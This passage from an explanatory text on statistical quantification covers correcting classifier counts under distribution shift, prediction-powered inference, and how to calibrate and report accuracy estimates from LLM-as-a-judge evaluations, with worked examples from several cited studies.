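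Wu and Resnick estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. They used Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, and calibrated it on about 1,150 comments from each platform, posted in August 2021. Five crowd workers labelled each comment. Whether Wu and Resnick assumed label shift or a stable calibration curve affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Late in the year, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption but more toxic under the second.

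Toxicity labels can be considered extrinsic, because readers react to words. But a writer's hostility may cause both the words and the reaction, and Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat this kind of common cause as anti-causal. If the main change is in the number of hostile writers, label shift may be a reasonable approximation.

Wu and Resnick suggest applying both assumptions to two independent classifiers and preferring the one under which the classifiers' estimates agree better. An unplanned version of this test became possible in May 2022, when Perspective began giving much lower scores. They calibrated the old and new versions on the same labelled comments. The mixture estimates dropped sharply at the changeover while the probabilistic counts changed little, which they take as evidence for a stable calibration curve.

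This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probabilistic count shrinks every change towards the original prevalence, so its estimates tend to agree even if they are wrong. A method that always repeated the original prevalence would pass the test perfectly. Two versions of the same service may also make similar mistakes. Wu and Resnick also suggest a more reliable test, which is to label a second sample, from one of the target datasets, and see which relation has stayed the same. Researchers can then use that relation for similar datasets, such as the other weeks of the year.

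### Labelling a random sample of the target

Someone who needs only one estimate can avoid choosing an assumption by labelling a random sample of the target. Card and Smith consider this almost certainly the best approach when the whole target is available, and suggest that a few hundred documents are often enough. With n labels and a prevalence of q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 1.7 percentage points for 300 labels at a prevalence of 10%. In their simulation, the estimate from the sample was more accurate than a probabilistic count with the same number of labels, even though the classifier had the correct form and only needed to learn its weights.

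A classifier can still make the labels go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines a small labelled sample with many predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the classifier, and more accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. For a prevalence, the formula given in *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, becomes

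q̂ = (1/m) · Σⱼ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum runs over m unlabelled target items and the second over n labelled ones, and f is the classifier's prediction. The first term is the uncorrected count. The second measures the predictions' average error and removes it.

Suppose the classifier in the running example labels 36 of 200 checked items positive, but only 20 are positive. The correction is (20 − 36)/200, or −8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 18% to 10%. If 49 are positive, the correction is +6.5 points and the estimate is 24.5%. The method is right under either kind of shift because the labelled items come from the target. With labelled items from the source, where half are positive and the classifier labels half positive, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 18%.

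Prediction-powered inference does not always reduce the number of labels needed. If f is 0 or 1 and the classifier makes errors about as often as positives occur, subtracting its predictions adds as much noise as it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a parameter λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. At λ = 0 the estimate is the share of positives in the labelled sample, and at λ = 1 it is the result of the formula above.

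Choosing which items to label can help even more. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier's scores to oversample kinds of items that would otherwise be rare. Someone could label equal numbers of predicted positives and predicted negatives, then weight the two results by 18% and 82%. The table shows how many labels it would take to reach a standard error of one percentage point with the running example's classifier and unlimited unlabelled items.

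| True prevalence | Random sample alone | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, best λ | Half from each predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 936 | 549 | 324 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Relying on label shift, when it is justified, greatly reduces the labelling needed. With 1,000 unlabelled items and known error rates, the adjusted count has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at a prevalence of 10%. A random sample would need about 400 labels to match it.

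### Guarantees for every class

Some applications need more than the class proportions. A hospital may want a classifier to list several possible diagnoses and include the true one at least 90% of the time for every disease, not only on average. The classifier lists each disease whose score passes that disease's cut-off, which requires finding the right cut-offs for the target.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data are not enough to guarantee useful prediction sets if any kind of shift is possible. Two targets can have identical features but different labels, and therefore need different cut-offs. A rule made without target labels must use the same cut-off for both, so to be safe for both it has to give unnecessarily long lists for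 one of them. A list of every disease would always satisfy the guarantee, but it would be useless.

With K classes and an allowed error of ε in each cut-off, the number of target labels needed is of the order of

K · log K / ε²

if researchers decide in advance how many items to label in each class. Halving the allowed error therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor K is there because each class needs its own cut-off, and log K because all the cut-offs must be right at once.

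Even a first usable cut-off takes many labels. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labelled items per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, the procedure includes it in every list. With random sampling, it takes especially many draws to get enough items from rare classes. In a simulation with 345 classes and a quota of 91 items per class, Han and colleagues randomly drew about 31,400 items, the sum of the quotas. When class frequencies varied by a factor of up to ten, an average of 59% of the classes had no usable cut-off.

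Tests on real shifts show that a good average can coexist with very poor results for one class. One image classifier used a single cut-off calibrated on clip art. On photographs, its lists of possible classes included the true class 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Separate cut-offs for each class, also calibrated on clip art, raised the worst result to 86%. When a system for recognising human actions was tested on data from a different sensor, separate cut-offs raised the worst result only from 0% to 0.1%.

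The lower bound applies to the worst case, so a method may need fewer target labels when researchers know what kind of shift to expect. In a simulation of pure label shift, setting a separate cut-off for each class on source data kept every class close to the intended coverage without any target labels.

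## Does the correction work when a language model is the classifier?

Researchers often have a language model grade thousands of outputs from another AI system, because people would take too long. They then report the share this judge accepts as the system's accuracy, or the share it rejects as the system's failure rate. This is classify and count, and it has the usual bias. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (tpr = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (fpr = 0.3). It accepts 42% of all answers when 20% are correct, and 84% when 90% are correct. The share it accepts equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%.

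In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a judge with these error rates and recommend the adjusted count, which turns the 42% into (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 20%. To measure the error rates, people label a calibration set, a smaller collection of outputs that the judge has also graded. (Papers on judges usually write q₁ for tpr and q₀ for 1 − fpr. Neither is related to the prevalence q.)

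### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with a method from disease surveys. It adds a few imaginary results to each count, such as one right and one wrong verdict for each class in the calibration set, before using a variance formula based on Rogan and Gladen's. The estimated error rate then stays above zero even if the judge made no errors in the calibration set.

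Suppose the judge accepts 42% of 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for calibration. The 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 5% to 32%. More than 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate, so having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow the interval.

In simulations with this judge, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. Intervals around the uncorrected count almost never contained it unless it was near 75%. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

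A better division of the calibration labels narrows the interval. With m₀ labels for incorrect answers and m₁ for correct ones, the recommended ratio is

m₀ / m₁ = (1 / share accepted − 1) · √(fpr / (1 − tpr))

A pilot sample of about ten labels per class supplies rough error rates for the formula. In the example, the formula assigns 141 of the 200 labels to incorrect answers, which lowers the standard error from 6.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The formula assumes both error rates are small, but this judge is less accurate than that, so assigning 172 labels to incorrect answers would lower the standard error further, to 5.7 points.

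Some users only need to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. For this purpose, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of correcting the count of flagged outputs. If a judge flags 90% of faulty outputs and 30% of sound ones, a limit of 10% faulty outputs becomes a limit of 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 36% flagged outputs.

Anyone who can pay for labels could also estimate accuracy directly by counting the correct answers in a random sample. When the true accuracy is 20%, this gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 labels, compared with 5.1 points if the same labels are used to measure the judge's error rates, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. For this judge, direct labelling is more precise at every true accuracy.

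Lee and colleagues worked out when the adjusted count is the more precise of the two estimates. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes has to be right at least 85% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the adjusted count is more precise when the true accuracy lies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

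### Adjusted count or prediction-powered inference?

When the labelled items are a random sample of the target, prediction-powered inference and its weighted version, PPI++, make better use of them than the adjusted count does. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled items from the judge's count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even this basic version has a lower variance than the adjusted count unless the judge is perfect.

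They also derived an estimator with the lowest possible variance. For yes-or-no verdicts, it estimates the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of rejected answers that are correct, then weights these shares by how often the judge accepts and rejects. If the judge accepts 60% of answers, and 75% of the accepted and 12.5% of the rejected ones are correct, the estimated share of correct answers is 0.6 · 75% + 0.4 · 12.5% = 50%. PPI++ and maximum likelihood are equally precise in large samples.

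The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas for three judges when the true accuracy is 50% and there are 200 random labels and unlimited judged answers.

| Judge | Labels alone | Adjusted count | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tpr 0.9, fpr 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| tpr 0.9, fpr 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| tpr 0.6, fpr 0.4 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

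A weak judge ruins the adjusted count, but PPI++ gives such a judge almost no weight and falls back on the human labels.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Both judges were weak at predicting users' votes, with a difference between tpr and fpr of only 0.14 to 0.46. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which a random tenth served as calibration labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals behaved as follows:

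| Method | Width of interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected count | Not reported here | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Adjusted count | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, but the judges added little even to PPI++. At a win rate of 50%, counting the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

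Prediction-powered inference also needs a minimum number of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, because the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce.

If the labels come from an older calibration set with a different share of correct answers, prediction-powered inference subtracts the wrong average error. The adjusted count still works if the error rates within each class stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where accuracy differed between the calibration and test data. Chen and colleagues assume that both datasets come from the same distribution and leave shifts to future work.

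The adjusted count is less precise with fresh random labels, but it can reuse old ones. This would save a lot of labeling for a company that tests a new model every week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Do the error rates carry over to another model?

Assuming that the judge's error rates are fixed amounts to assuming label shift, which means that correct answers from the old and new models must be equally easy for the judge to recognise, and so must incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues argue that stable error rates are plausible because evaluators use the same judge and instructions throughout. But error rates also depend on the answers. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one, and those that remain may be harder to spot.

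Suppose the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 for a new model that is right half the time. The judge accepts 0.9 · 50% + 0.4 · 50% = 65% of the answers, and the old correction turns this into (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 58%. This is still closer to the true 50% than the uncorrected 65%, but an interval based on a large calibration set could easily exclude 50%.

The same judge's error rates can vary with the difficulty of the items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates measured on a full test set to easier subsets, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, so chance is not a good explanation.

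A judge's error rates also depend on how similar it is to the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. If a judge and a model choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the overestimates were especially large for models from the judge's own provider or family. The second finding is better evidence that error rates varied, because classify and count overestimates low accuracies even when the rates are fixed. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

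### Sharing calibration labels between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when evaluators skip this step. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and estimated the difference between the two models' accuracy on the rest, where the true difference was known.

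The table shows results in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers mean Gemma 3 was better, and brackets contain 95% intervals. The shared correction used only Qwen's error rates, while the other corrections used labels from both models.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected count | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
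| Adjusted count, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Adjusted count, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far below zero. The judge had accepted the reasoning behind 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. These rates may be unusual, because a model can choose the right answer after poor reasoning, and rejecting that reasoning then counts as an error by the judge.

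Sharing error rates makes such a reversal worse because fpr cancels out when the two adjusted counts are subtracted:

estimated difference = difference between the judge's counts / (tpr − fpr)

As long as tpr is larger than fpr, the correction cannot change which model ranks higher. It only widens the gap, here from 12.7 to 33 points. PPI++ cannot change the ranking either, because Fiedler showed that it becomes identical to the adjusted count when it has to recover one model's accuracy from another model's labels.

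Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide in biology. PPI++ did much better overall, although its biology interval also missed the true difference. That miss may be due to chance in the one random split of the questions that Fiedler used, since PPI++ has no systematic bias when the labels are a random sample. The other judge gave similar results, but they came from the same split, so they don't rule out chance.

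Fiedler proposes trusting a corrected comparison only if tpr − fpr (Youden's J) is large enough for a stable correction and similar for both models. In biology, Mistral Large clearly failed both checks, with values of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two almost equally accurate models. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models, especially when their accuracies are close.

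These checks require labels from every model, so they use up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. Small samples may also be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two versions of a system separately with 48 labels each, and the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. Sharing makes most sense after larger tests have found that a particular judge's error rates are stable across similar models.

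### When the judge reports no faults

A judge may also miss most of the faults. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares automatic quality checks with thorough human review of conversations in which an AI agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, and the pooled rate across batches was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the final pass-or-fail check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

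If the reported share is zero, the adjusted count is −fpr / (tpr − fpr), which is zero or negative whenever tpr is larger than fpr, so the correction cannot recover any of the 23 defects. If the reported share is not zero, a low tpr makes the correction very large. For example, if the check flags 10% of conversations and its tpr is 0.2, the corrected failure rate is 50% with an fpr of 0 and 33% with an fpr of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues present such figures only as illustrations, because they had not measured fpr and their 18% is a share of problem types rather than of conversations.

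Despite the zero, the language model wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 conversations in a set of 220. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

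The problem goes beyond the zero count. On an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not responded. Correcting that number would not show how many conversations had quality problems, because the check did not detect them. The notes would be a more promising starting point, once someone had measured how often they appear in good and bad conversations.

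Human reviewers also make mistakes. When two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were flagged by both. The correction treats human labels as the truth, so errors in those labels carry over into the corrected estimate.

### Reporting a corrected rate

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report a count made by a language model judge. It measures how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. Human and AI reviews of 82 papers gave 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to check by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair matched.

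They first tested this judge on 164 pairs with known answers. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so its tpr was 87.1% and its fpr was 3.2%. They published these counts and showed the results before and after correction:

| Reviewers | Judge's count | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
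| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The intervals account for uncertainty in the error rates and for differences between papers. The correction hardly changes the estimated rate at which two AI models repeat each other, but it nearly halves the rate for two humans, because false positives matter most when real matches are rare. Before correction, AI reviewers repeat each other about 3.5 times as often as humans do, and after correction, about six times as often. The corrected ratio depends heavily on the three false positives in the calibration set.

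The calibration set contained no pairs of human criticisms, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the calibration set. They describe this as their main untested assumption.

The correction may also be off because the calibration set has a different mix of non-matching pairs. The two criticisms concerned the same part of the paper in 29% of its non-matching pairs, compared with only about 9% of the human pairs that the judge called non-matching. Pairs about the same part are probably easier to mistake for matches. If all three false positives were of this kind, the fpr for human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected overlap between humans would be about 6% instead of 3.4%. AI reviewers would still repeat each other far more often than humans do.
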